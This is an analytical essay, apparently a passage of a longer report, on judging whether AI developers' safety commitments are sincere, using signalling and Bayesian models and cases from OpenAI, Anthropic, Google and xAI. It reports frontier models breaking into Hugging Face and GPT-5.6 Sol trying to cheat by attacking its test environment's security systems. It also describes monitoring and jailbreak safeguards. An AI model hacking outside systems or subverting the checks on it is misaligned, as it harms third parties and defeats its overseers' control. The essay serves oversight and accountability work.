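Wang and colleagues counted only what the companies had published about themselves and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses. They point out that the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, so a company could keep the other seven and still score badly. A company that did little could also score well if it described its actions in the right terms.

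Companies scored 92.2 per cent on average for marking AI-generated audio and images, but many earned their points because they made no audio or image models. All sixteen companies got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same government consortium. Meta got the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for helpful steps even where a company's other conduct contradicted them.

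Companies scored worst on securing model weights, where eleven of the sixteen got zero. The paper gives the average as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, but only the lower figure is possible if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks. Companies have good reason not to describe their defences in public. Some signatories mostly do not develop models, so they have few weights to protect. A zero may therefore reflect neglect, a choice not to disclose, or a commitment that hardly applied.

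The gap between early and late signatories is therefore firm evidence about disclosure but weaker evidence about conduct, since it does not show whether signing changed what any company did. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to fulfil each commitment, partly so that outsiders can compare it with what the companies would have done anyway.

### Early adopters who wrote the template

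The July signatories also had an advantage that the early cities lacked. The July version of the White House text covered models more powerful than any then available. The available models it listed were GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2, all made by companies signing that day. If the commitments described what these companies already did, the companies would score well without changing anything, and a high score would reflect sincere but symbolic adoption.

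The timing of a safety framework is also weak evidence of its developer's motives. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote theirs before a standard form existed, so the fact that they didn't copy one does little to show that their motives were practical. Outsiders now look for the structure of Anthropic's first policy in other developers' frameworks. A later developer with a similar document may have wanted approval, or may have judged that the existing structure was sensible. One with a different document risks a low mark for leaving out the expected parts.

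Publishing first could also bring prestige, as it did for the elite Turkish organisations. Anthropic presents itself as a developer that puts safety first, and a framework supports that claim with customers, recruits and legislators. Anthropic may also have believed that its models were becoming dangerous and that it needed rules for them, and publishing early fits both motives.

Early adoption also doesn't guarantee that a promise will last. Anthropic, the first to adopt a framework, later dropped its central pledge to pause. The two-stage model concerns an organisation's reasons at the time of adoption, and those reasons can weaken as a commitment becomes harder to keep. Comparing early and late adopters by the promises they have kept would also favour the late adopters, because they have had less time to break them.

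## Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists judge a company's promise by what the company gives up to make it, regardless of when it was made. A statement is cheap talk if it costs nothing to make, binds nobody and cannot be verified. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker has no reason to mislead, as when a neighbour mentions that the bus is running late. It is harder to trust when the speaker would gain from a false impression. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can still learn in that case in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982).

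### What an interested speaker can convey

Suppose that a developer's true rigour about safety is a number between 0 and 1, which only the developer knows. To an outsider who has heard nothing, every value is equally likely. The developer makes a statement, and the outsider then settles on an estimate of its rigour. The outsider wants this estimate to be accurate, while the developer wants it to be 0.1 too high. Each of them loses the square of the distance between the estimate and the figure they would prefer:

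outsider's loss = (a − θ)²

developer's loss = (a − θ − b)²

Here θ is the true rigour, a is the outsider's estimate, and b is the bias, the amount by which the developer wants to seem better than it is.

The developer can't credibly just state its number. If outsiders believed exact figures, a developer at 0.5 would claim 0.6. Outsiders would learn to subtract 0.1, developers would add another 0.1 to compensate, and the figures would soon mean nothing.

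A cruder statement can survive. Suppose developers call themselves either "basic" or "rigorous", and those below some point t on the scale choose "basic". An outsider who hears "basic" estimates the middle of the lower group, t/2, and one who hears "rigorous" estimates the middle of the upper group, (1 + t)/2. A developer exactly at t must find the two statements equally attractive, or its neighbours on one side would switch. It wants to appear as t + b, so that figure must lie halfway between the two estimates:

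t + b = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2], which gives t = ½ − 2b

With a bias of 0.1, the split falls at 0.3 and the two estimates are 0.15 and 0.65. A developer at 0.2 would like to be estimated at 0.3. It calls itself "basic" because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is. It would prefer to exaggerate a little, but the only other label would raise the estimate to 0.65, which is too high.

A third statement is not possible at this bias. By the same reasoning, each group must be wider than the one below it by 4b, or 0.4 here. Three groups would need widths of x, x + 0.4 and x + 0.8, which add up to more than 1.2 on a scale of length 1. At a bias of 0.25, the point dividing the two groups reaches zero, so every developer makes the same statement.

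| Bias | Statements that survive | Where the scale splits | Reduction in the outsider's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | nowhere | 0% |

These are the best cases. Whatever the bias, outsiders may ignore what developers tell them, and then developers have no reason to choose their words carefully.

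### Adjectives in a safety policy

At a bias of 0.1, "sound", "strong", "rigorous" and "industry-leading" all convey the same thing. Seven developers in ten would belong to the upper group and would choose one of these flattering words, so a reader who meets any of them should raise the estimate from 0.5 to 0.65, however strong the word is. Meta's description of its new framework as "more rigorous" should raise the estimate by about that much, at most.

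Admissions are more informative. In the example, when a developer calls itself "basic", the estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.15, a change more than twice as large. This is a reason to take seriously Anthropic's remark that its assessments of Claude Opus 4.6 were more subjective than it would like.

Nobody has measured the bias of a real developer, and it may well be above 0.25. In the model, a developer at 0.2 does not want to be taken for one at 0.65, but it is not obvious why a real company would avoid this. Perhaps customers and regulators would hold it to the higher standard, or investors would worry that it was too cautious to compete. If neither concern matters much to developers, they will all choose the most flattering words available, and outsiders will learn nothing from those words.

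Investors' worries could also make a public statement more credible. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, showed that a speaker who would mislead either of two audiences in private may be honest in public when the two want to hear different things. A developer might like legislators to think it careful and investors to think it fast, but both can read the same policy.

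The model applies only to statements that outsiders can't check. They can't check Amazon's promise of "appropriate" safeguards, because Amazon decides what is appropriate, but they could check whether xAI met the deadline for its full framework.

### When paying for a signal works

A developer that wants outsiders to believe more than cheap talk allows can do something expensive. Cost alone is not enough, though. A maker of reliable washing machines can offer a ten-year guarantee because it expects few repairs, while the same guarantee would ruin a maker of bad ones. Buyers learn something from the guarantee because it costs the two makers different amounts. Michael Spence (1973) built the theory of such signals in *Job Market Signaling*, with education as his example. Economists call the result separating, because the two types of company act differently, and it requires that

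cost to the sincere < benefit of being believed < cost to the insincere

Suppose a reputation for safety is worth $100 million to a developer in recruits and contracts. A delay for security work costs an indifferent developer $150 million but a sincere one only $60 million, because the sincere developer values the work and would have done some of it anyway. Only the sincere developer delays. If the reputation were worth $200 million, both would delay, and outsiders could not tell from the delay whether either was sincere, even though it cost each developer just as much as before.

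James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways governments can make their threats believable. A government can sink costs by spending money up front that it can't recover, for example on mobilising troops. Or it can tie its hands by making a public threat, which does it no harm unless it backs down and voters punish it. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but this carries a greater risk of war because it makes retreat harder.

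A developer sinks costs when it spends computing power on monitoring or keeps a finished model off the market. It ties its hands when it makes an if-then commitment that would be painful to break. Most safety frameworks tie a developer's hands only loosely, because the developer can rewrite the commitment. A commitment that was harder to rewrite would have a drawback like the one Fearon described, since the developer might have to go through with a pause that had turned out to be pointless.

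### Promises that are sincere when made

A company can mean a promise and still not want to keep it when the time comes. Economists call this time inconsistency. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the example of a flood plain. A government would like people to build elsewhere, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences there. But if people build anyway, the government's best choice is then to protect them. People foresee this and build, so the government has reason to abandon a policy it meant when it announced it, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

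A promise to pause has the same structure. The company gets most of the benefits early, when recruits join and legislators are reassured, and bears the cost later, when a dangerous and valuable model is nearly ready. Unexpected competition makes the promise even harder to keep. Anthropic's argument for dropping its pledge to pause concerned what would happen if one developer paused while others carried on, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

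A company could make that argument whether or not it had meant its pledge, but time inconsistency suggests something to look for when the pledge is made. A company that foresees its own temptation and wants to resist it has a reason to bind itself early, for instance by letting an outsider decide whether the condition has been met. A company that keeps that decision to itself may want a way out. It may also have thought, reasonably enough in 2023, that nobody yet knew how to write a rule worth committing to.

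### Buybacks that companies announced and did not finish

Share buybacks allow a test of this reasoning because companies gain from the announcement but pay only when they buy. Konan Chan, David Ikenberry, Inmoo Lee and Yanzhi Wang studied more than 7,600 buyback programmes announced between 1980 and 2000. Companies that showed signs of financial distress were less likely to follow through, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Study: Some stock repurchase plans just empty promises*.

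Distress alone can't show an intention to mislead. A struggling company has more reason to want a quick rise in its share price, but it also has less cash to buy shares, so it may have announced the programme in good faith and run short. The researchers therefore also looked at companies that had used aggressive accounting to make their earnings look better but whose share prices had fallen anyway. These companies bought back fewer shares than healthy ones. Their accounting is a separate sign that managers were willing to flatter the company, which a shortage of cash would not explain. Ikenberry still called the evidence circumstantial and thought that misleading programmes were rare.

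Stacey Jacobsen and Utpal Bhattacharya offered a more charitable explanation for unfinished buybacks. They analysed 7,602 companies that announced buybacks between 1985 and 2012, and found that 24 per cent bought nothing in the fiscal year of the announcement. According to *Why Do Some Firms Announce Stock Buybacks But Not Follow Through?*, a summary from Jacobsen's university, SMU, share prices rose by an average of 2.5 per cent around the announcement. The gain was larger for companies that then bought nothing.

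In their account, many of these companies were obscure and underpriced. The announcement attracted traders, who saw that the shares were underpriced and bought them, so the company no longer needed to buy them itself. Well-known companies already had traders' attention, so they had to buy shares to show that theirs were underpriced. An announcement alone can therefore work if it leads people to examine something they can check.

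AI developers are more like the well-known companies. Many people already read their announcements, but few outsiders can see what happens inside, apart from the embedded evaluators some developers have begun to admit. A new framework is unlikely to prompt the kind of discovery the traders made, so developers have to rely on costly acts to show that they are sincere.

The accounting clue may carry over to AI developers. An outsider could check whether a developer exaggerates in areas where independent testers can catch it, such as benchmark scores, and trust its safety claims less if it does. Financial distress is harder to apply. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI does not expect a profit before 2030, yet it announced a longer list of pauses that summer than its rivals did. A developer may feel more pressure to abandon a promise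 because of a rival's next model than because of a shortage of cash.

### OpenAI's pauses in August 2026

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI halted work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the latest models it planned to release, and it held back its largest planned run, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). That run was still on hold on 18 August.

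These pauses were costly. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had delayed Astra by "a certain number of weeks". But after the breach, even a company that cared nothing about catastrophes would probably have done the same. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Sam Altman as saying that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training. A company whose models have just attacked another business has to repair its test environments, because it risks lawsuits and investigations if it happens again.

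The pause in work on Astra is better evidence, because Astra had no part in the breach. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) explained that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development of a model that reached the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced the pause before confirming that Astra had reached that level, based on expert assessments and a few days of test results. A company looking for an excuse to continue could have asked for more tests.

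But the announcement also had benefits. Saying that a model may be dangerously good at hacking advertises it to anyone who buys security software, and by early August OpenAI badly needed to look careful. The Astra pause also overlapped with repairs that the breach had made necessary, so its extra cost may have been small.

OpenAI's monitoring, by contrast, is a continuing expense. Automated detectors examine a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which can alert staff. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company put the overhead at roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute being monitored, meaning the compute used to run a model rather than to adjust its weights.

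The overhead is a fifth of the computing power under monitoring, not of OpenAI's total, and OpenAI did not disclose how large the monitored part is. If that part were a tenth of the total, the overhead would be 2 per cent of the total, and if it were half, 10 per cent. According to The Next Web, OpenAI told a reporter that it would not pass the cost on to customers.

The monitoring also protects OpenAI from another embarrassing breach, so even an indifferent company might well pay for some of it. The system's scale would be better evidence of sincerity than its existence, but only OpenAI knows the scale. OpenAI could also cut the monitoring back later without outsiders noticing. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought the effort looked genuine but expected market pressure to affect how long it lasted.

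OpenAI made a more visible sacrifice on 28 September. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. Holding back a nearly finished product costs more than delaying an early one, and outsiders can see whether it goes on sale. But OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to halt, because the unauthorised behaviour it was worried about would have angered paying customers.

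### Anthropic's delay and its share price

In August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards were good enough that it did not need to slow down. On 30 November, eleven days after the company's stock market debut, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety work by then. Scripps News reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

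Its shares rose roughly 7 per cent when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. They closed up 15.9 per cent at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company's market value grew by about $190 billion that day.

If the announcement caused that rise, the delay is a weaker signal, because the benefit would have far exceeded the cost and an indifferent company would gladly have made the same announcement. Amodei had described the delays as costly, but shareholders apparently disagreed.

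But the rise is poor evidence about the cost, because other events may also have moved the price. MSCI was adding the shares to its indexes that evening, so the many funds that copy those indexes had to buy them. The shares had already risen about 11 per cent on the Friday before, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026). The German article *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) also mentions rumours of strong November revenue and of an Anthropic announcement about encryption.

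Investors who had read Anthropic's 26 October filing for its share sale also knew most of this already, because the company wrote there that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. The rise on 30 November therefore can't measure what the delay cost, although it may partly reflect relief that the company was not planning anything more drastic. The pay plans that Westphal and Zajac studied give another reason not to rely on share prices, since investors rewarded the plans whether or not companies used them.

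The strength of the signal depends on the cost Anthropic expected when it chose to delay. It made that choice before it had a public share price, and it listed the delay in a filing as a risk to its business. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported the company's warning that such pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors. False statements in such a filing carry legal penalties, so the delay is probably real. The warning about its cost is weaker evidence, because companies have good reason to list every risk they can think of, and Anthropic's list ran to about 94 pages.

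Amodei argued that six weeks is "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier supports him. At that rate, six weeks would give up about as much progress as twelve weeks would have the year before.

Anthropic had also shifted dozens of technical staff from building models to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company used the pause to fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. Losing a hundred model builders would be expensive for a company indifferent to safety, so the reassignments are a better signal than the delay.

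Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points". His main example is Mythos, a model that he says the company held back from February to June, probably losing much of a several-month lead. He made that argument only in October. If Anthropic did make this sacrifice and went months without advertising it, it is less likely to have done so for show.

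*Same Song, New Ticker*, in the newsletter Tech Trenches, answers that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic also kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before the share sale. The newsletter accepts that something moved, because a false filing would carry legal risk, but it says Anthropic presented the same fact to investors as a risk and to the public as leadership.

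That last complaint is weaker than it sounds, because both documents were public, so neither audience was misled, and a delay can be a safety measure and still put revenue at risk. The stronger objection is that Anthropic had commercial reasons for the delay. It told investors that it wanted to protect its model weights and intellectual property from theft. A company that cared only about profit would want that too, and if it was short of computing power, it might have postponed a large training run anyway to serve its customers.

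In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer thezvi had read the October filing as playing down the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety, and as a sign that it would slow down only if the whole industry did. The six-week delay, announced without a matching promise from any rival, suggests somewhat more willingness than that. After the November essay, thezvi still judged the record mixed, because Anthropic sometimes made sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes did not, and sometimes had little choice.

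The company's new rule on self-improvement requires a smaller sacrifice. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. He can reasonably say that a company can accept a long wait only if its rivals wait too, which is the same problem that ended the pledge to pause. Anthropic also exempts safety research and decides for itself what qualifies, so outsiders would struggle to notice a breach.

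The share price may matter more for later signals than for this one. Other developers have now seen a company announce a delay and end the day worth more, and a developer that expects the same reward can delay without caring much about safety. Anthropic's own signal could still become stronger if a rival releases a better model in January and Anthropic extends the delay anyway. It would then be giving up a measurable number of customers after the good publicity from November had faded.

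## Commitments whose conditions have not yet been met

Anthropic's delay was informative because the company had to give something up. Most if-then commitments have not yet required this of developers, because no model has met the condition. For example, a developer that promises to halt work on any model that can improve itself without human help can keep that promise by carrying on as usual until it has such a model, whether or not it would ever halt.

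METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) already predicted that voluntary commitments would be insufficient. Some commitments also stay untested by design. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, requires at least one risk tier that the model has not reached. A framework needs such tiers to be useful for planning, but outsiders can't learn from them whether the developer will keep its word.

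### Bayes' rule and an untested promise

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how far a piece of evidence should change an estimate. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of sincerity after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the developer is sincere than if it is not. Suppose outsiders initially put the probability that a developer is sincere at 50 per cent, or odds of 1 to 1.

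Until a commitment's condition is met, sincere and insincere firms are both certain to comply. The likelihood ratio is therefore 100/100, or 1, and the estimated probability that a firm is sincere stays at 50 per cent, even after ten years of such compliance.

Suppose a model then crosses the threshold, and sincere firms comply 90 per cent of the time and insincere ones 30 per cent. Some sincere firms fail to comply because they are disorganised, or because of time inconsistency, where a promise they meant has become too burdensome to keep. Some insincere firms comply because the safeguards are cheap or because someone is watching.

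| What outsiders see | Probability if sincere | Probability if insincere | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance before the threshold | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |
| Compliance after the threshold | 90% | 30% | 3 | 75% |
| Breach after the threshold | 10% | 70% | 1/7 | 12.5% |

A breach changes the estimate more than compliance does because sincere firms rarely breach in this example, but that depends on the promise. If the safeguard were so hard to build that sincere firms failed 40 per cent of the time, a breach would lower the estimate only to about 36 per cent. Trivial lapses, such as Anthropic's late tests in 2024, are common among both kinds of firm, so they hardly change the estimate.

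The result also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who began at 20 per cent would rise only to 43 per cent after seeing the developer comply. Two people who see a developer keep a promise should both trust it more than before, but they may therefore still disagree about how much to trust it.

### Who decides that the condition is true

In the example, everyone can see when the model crosses the threshold. In reality, the developer usually runs and interprets the tests, so a firm can escape its promise without breaking it by concluding that the model is below the threshold. The decoupling then occurs in the measurement, and the firm appears fully compliant to outsiders.

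Suppose outsiders think a firm is as likely to be sincere as not, and that its new model is as likely to have crossed the threshold as not. If the model has crossed it, sincere firms admit this 90 per cent of the time and insincere ones 40 per cent, and no firm claims a crossing that didn't happen. A firm's announcement that its model falls short lowers the estimated probability that it is sincere only from 50 to 41 per cent, because sincere firms often make the same announcement truthfully. But if outsiders have their own reasons to be 90 per cent sure that the model crossed, the same announcement lowers the estimate to 23 per cent. In either case, an admission raises it from 50 to 69 per cent before the firm has applied any safeguard.

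Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy and later joined the company, said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant capabilities (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). Crossing certain thresholds would have obliged the company to slow down while its competitors kept building. He added that he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

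Karnofsky had a reason to stress the pressure, since he was defending a revised policy that removed it. Still, his admission that the company judged its own safety under pressure deserves some weight, because a company gains little when a senior employee says this. His view that the judgments were reasonable deserves less weight, because a loyal insider would probably say so whether or not it was true.

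Karnofsky was mainly worried about thresholds that Anthropic had not reached. Staff understood the policy to require protection against government-backed hackers at those levels, which he thought the company could not achieve in time without a pause. The temptation to deny crossing a threshold should be strongest where the required response is most burdensome. A developer's willingness to admit crossing thresholds with manageable safeguards is therefore a poor guide to what it will do at the more burdensome ones.

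A developer can also avoid a threshold by not testing a model. Google DeepMind's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a slower reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The update scored 84.6 per cent on a benchmark of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. Google replied that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. It later added that it had run further safety tests and that the model had passed them.

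Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and documented it separately. Gallagher suspects from the timing that Deep Think had been running on that model all along. If Google did run the further tests, it did the work its framework called for but gave outsiders no way to check it.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic had committed to apply its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections once a model crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It activated them in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic had run a randomised trial and still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The company could have used this uncertainty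 as an excuse to delay ASL-3.

The safeguards against misuse were mainly classifiers, automated filters that block help with such weapons. They had to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's restrictions. According to Karnofsky, this took co-operation from many departments that had other priorities, and Anthropic would not have managed it without something very like its policy. To call adoption substantive, outsiders need to know what a company would have done without its framework. They rarely get such direct testimony about this. Karnofsky worked on the policy, but he also said he was unsure whether the goal had been worth the effort, which he would be unlikely to volunteer if he only wanted to promote the policy.

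Anthropic's compliance on security is harder to judge. The company limited how fast data could leave the systems holding its model weights, to make the weights harder to steal. But staff disagreed about whether ASL-3 also required protection against technical employees with authorised access to the weights. Version 2.2 of the policy, issued about a week before the activation, excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers. Karnofsky thought stopping such people would have been unrealistic in the time available. He may be right, but a company that had found it could not meet its own standard would have made the same change. The classifiers are therefore better evidence of sincerity than the security measures.

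### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires tighter security for a model with High capability in cybersecurity. It also requires safeguards against misuse by customers before the model is released, and safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its developers' intentions) before large-scale use inside the company.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level but could not rule it out. The model had passed all three of OpenAI's tests, which covered finding and exploiting software flaws, doing so consistently, and carrying out a complete attack on a simulated network.

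OpenAI had decided that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, was not consistent enough to count as High. On the benchmark linked to consistency, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87. OpenAI ran 34 tasks three times each, so the gap is about three attempts in 102, which could be chance. OpenAI also regards passing all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for the High level, so it could have argued that GPT-5.3-Codex fell short too. It did not, which is evidence in its favour.

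The dispute was about what OpenAI then had to do. OpenAI applied safeguards against misuse. Inside the company, it monitored the model's work only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal use. It argued that it did not have to produce such a report. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the misalignment safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

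The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's new law. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the company said it was "confident in our compliance". A spokesperson said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy on proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

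The framework includes the words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" in its description of the risk, but the list of required safeguards beside it contains no such condition. OpenAI's reading is therefore possible, but the critics' is more natural, and OpenAI conceded that the text could give that impression. It promised to make its meaning explicit in later versions.

OpenAI's reading also made the commitment depend on long-range autonomy, which is hard to measure. The company said it had no robust tests for it and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. The same system card reports a finding from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, that GPT-5.3-Codex was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. This makes it less certain that the model lacks long-range autonomy, although analysing software for that long is not the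 same as conducting an attack unaided.

Surprise cannot explain the missing safeguards either, because OpenAI had predicted in its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, published the previous November, that its models would soon cross the High threshold.

When a breach is disputed, a reader can apply Bayes' rule to both possibilities and average the results, weighting each by its probability. With the invented rates in the table, someone 70 per cent sure that OpenAI had breached its commitment would end at about 31 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent if they were certain.

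### xAI's numerical limit

xAI's framework of August 2025 left much less to judgement. If a model lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure, xAI would not deploy it. One week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9 per cent, according to Gallagher.

xAI replied that the limit did not apply because this was a coding model. The argument has some merit, since people use a coding assistant to write software and seldom ask it for its beliefs. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater with models that act on their own, as coding models do. xAI could also have written the exception into the framework a week earlier, when it must have known that the model was coming. The exact number had left no room to argue about the result, so the company argued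 about which models the rule covered.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 per cent. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but she also places it just below the limit, which makes sense only if it is the share of lies. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone would typically move such a score by about 1.6 points, so 49 per cent is barely distinguishable from 51. A sincere company could land there by luck, and so could one that adjusted its model until it passed. xAI is also missing from METR's lists of developers that specify how often they test and that intend to draw out a model's full capabilities.

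### Astra and the Critical threshold

About two weeks before OpenAI said that Astra might have reached the Critical level, outsiders were asking whether other models already had. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Nolan (2026) quoted several experts who thought the attack met OpenAI's definition of Critical. OpenAI did not answer that question and said it was conducting a thorough review.

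Under the framework, a model reaches the Critical level if it can either exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought that a plain reading covered the July attack, but he accepted that the flaws involved might not have been severe enough to meet the first test. The second test is also open to argument, because OpenAI would have to decide whether Hugging Face was a hardened target and whether the attack strategy was new.

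OpenAI later said that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High and that Astra was the first model it had designated Critical, so it had not designated the unreleased system Critical either. This resembles the denial in the example, which outsiders have their own reasons to doubt. Because the attack was public, OpenAI's silence in July counted against it more than silence about an ordinary test result would have.

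OpenAI treated Astra differently. On 1 September it published the evidence for the model's designation. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a benchmark of writing attacks for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments it also broke out of a hardened browser and went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of a hardened operating system.

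The framework committed OpenAI to "halt further development" at this level until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped the Astra work that fell short of its new security controls and continued the work that met them. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before it confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold. Along with that confirmation, it announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

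Outsiders could not check that judgement against a standard set beforehand. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but on 18 August 2026, when Astra may already have reached that level, OpenAI was still promising to revise it. The commitment said almost nothing about what OpenAI had to do once its condition was met, so even a sincere company would have had to write a good standard in a hurry, and an insincere one could have written a standard it already met.

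OpenAI defended its safeguards with test results. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left them a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56 per cent of these tests and Astra in none. These are large improvements, but OpenAI designed the tests after deciding what had gone wrong in July, and it decided how good the results had to be.

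### Evidence available before a trigger

Before a dangerous model exists, one clue to a developer's sincerity is whether it builds safeguards ahead of need. If 80 per cent of sincere firms did so and 40 per cent of insincere ones, the likelihood ratio would be 2, and seeing a firm build them early would raise the estimated probability that it is sincere from 50 to 67 per cent. The ratio is lower for safeguards that the firm would want anyway. Protecting model weights from theft is therefore weaker evidence than building a filter that annoys paying customers, because the weights are the company's most valuable property and the filter serves little purpose besides safety.

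OpenAI committed in its framework to start work on safeguards when a model looked likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. OpenAI says it did this for biology in June 2025. For cybersecurity, it had outside testers spend 3,526 hours attacking its new monitoring system between December 2025 and January 2026, before it released GPT-5.3-Codex. One group found six complete universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeated the system on every example the group tried. The other found 132 cases that the system should have blocked but didn't. OpenAI released the model anyway, judging the remaining risk small enough, and published the figures.

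An insincere company would have been less likely to commission that much testing and even less likely to publish such results. But OpenAI had not built adequate safeguards against misalignment during those months. Outsiders can infer little about one commitment from early work on another in the same framework, so they need to assess each one separately.

A developer could also rehearse by treating a current model as if it had crossed a threshold, then seeing how long staff took to apply the safeguards and whether anyone had the authority to stop a training run. This would be good evidence that the developer was able to follow its framework, and a developer that had passed such a drill could not plausibly blame a later breach on confusion. It would be weaker evidence of willingness, because a drill does not require giving up a product launch. OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face attack were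 a harsher test than any rehearsal.

Publishing test methods in advance makes it harder to hide decoupling in the measurement. It is most useful to publish the passing mark and the methods for drawing out a model's abilities, so that outsiders with access can repeat the test. OpenAI sets indicative marks beforehand but leaves the final decision to "holistic judgment". Its internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can reject. One of the three cybersecurity tests for GPT-5.3-Codex uses a public benchmark, but another uses a simulated network that OpenAI developed itself, so outsiders could repeat only part of the assessment.

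A published forecast also has some value, because it makes it awkward to deny later that a commitment's condition has been met. OpenAI predicted in November 2025 that its models would soon reach the High level, so it would have had trouble explaining why several stronger models in a row had not.

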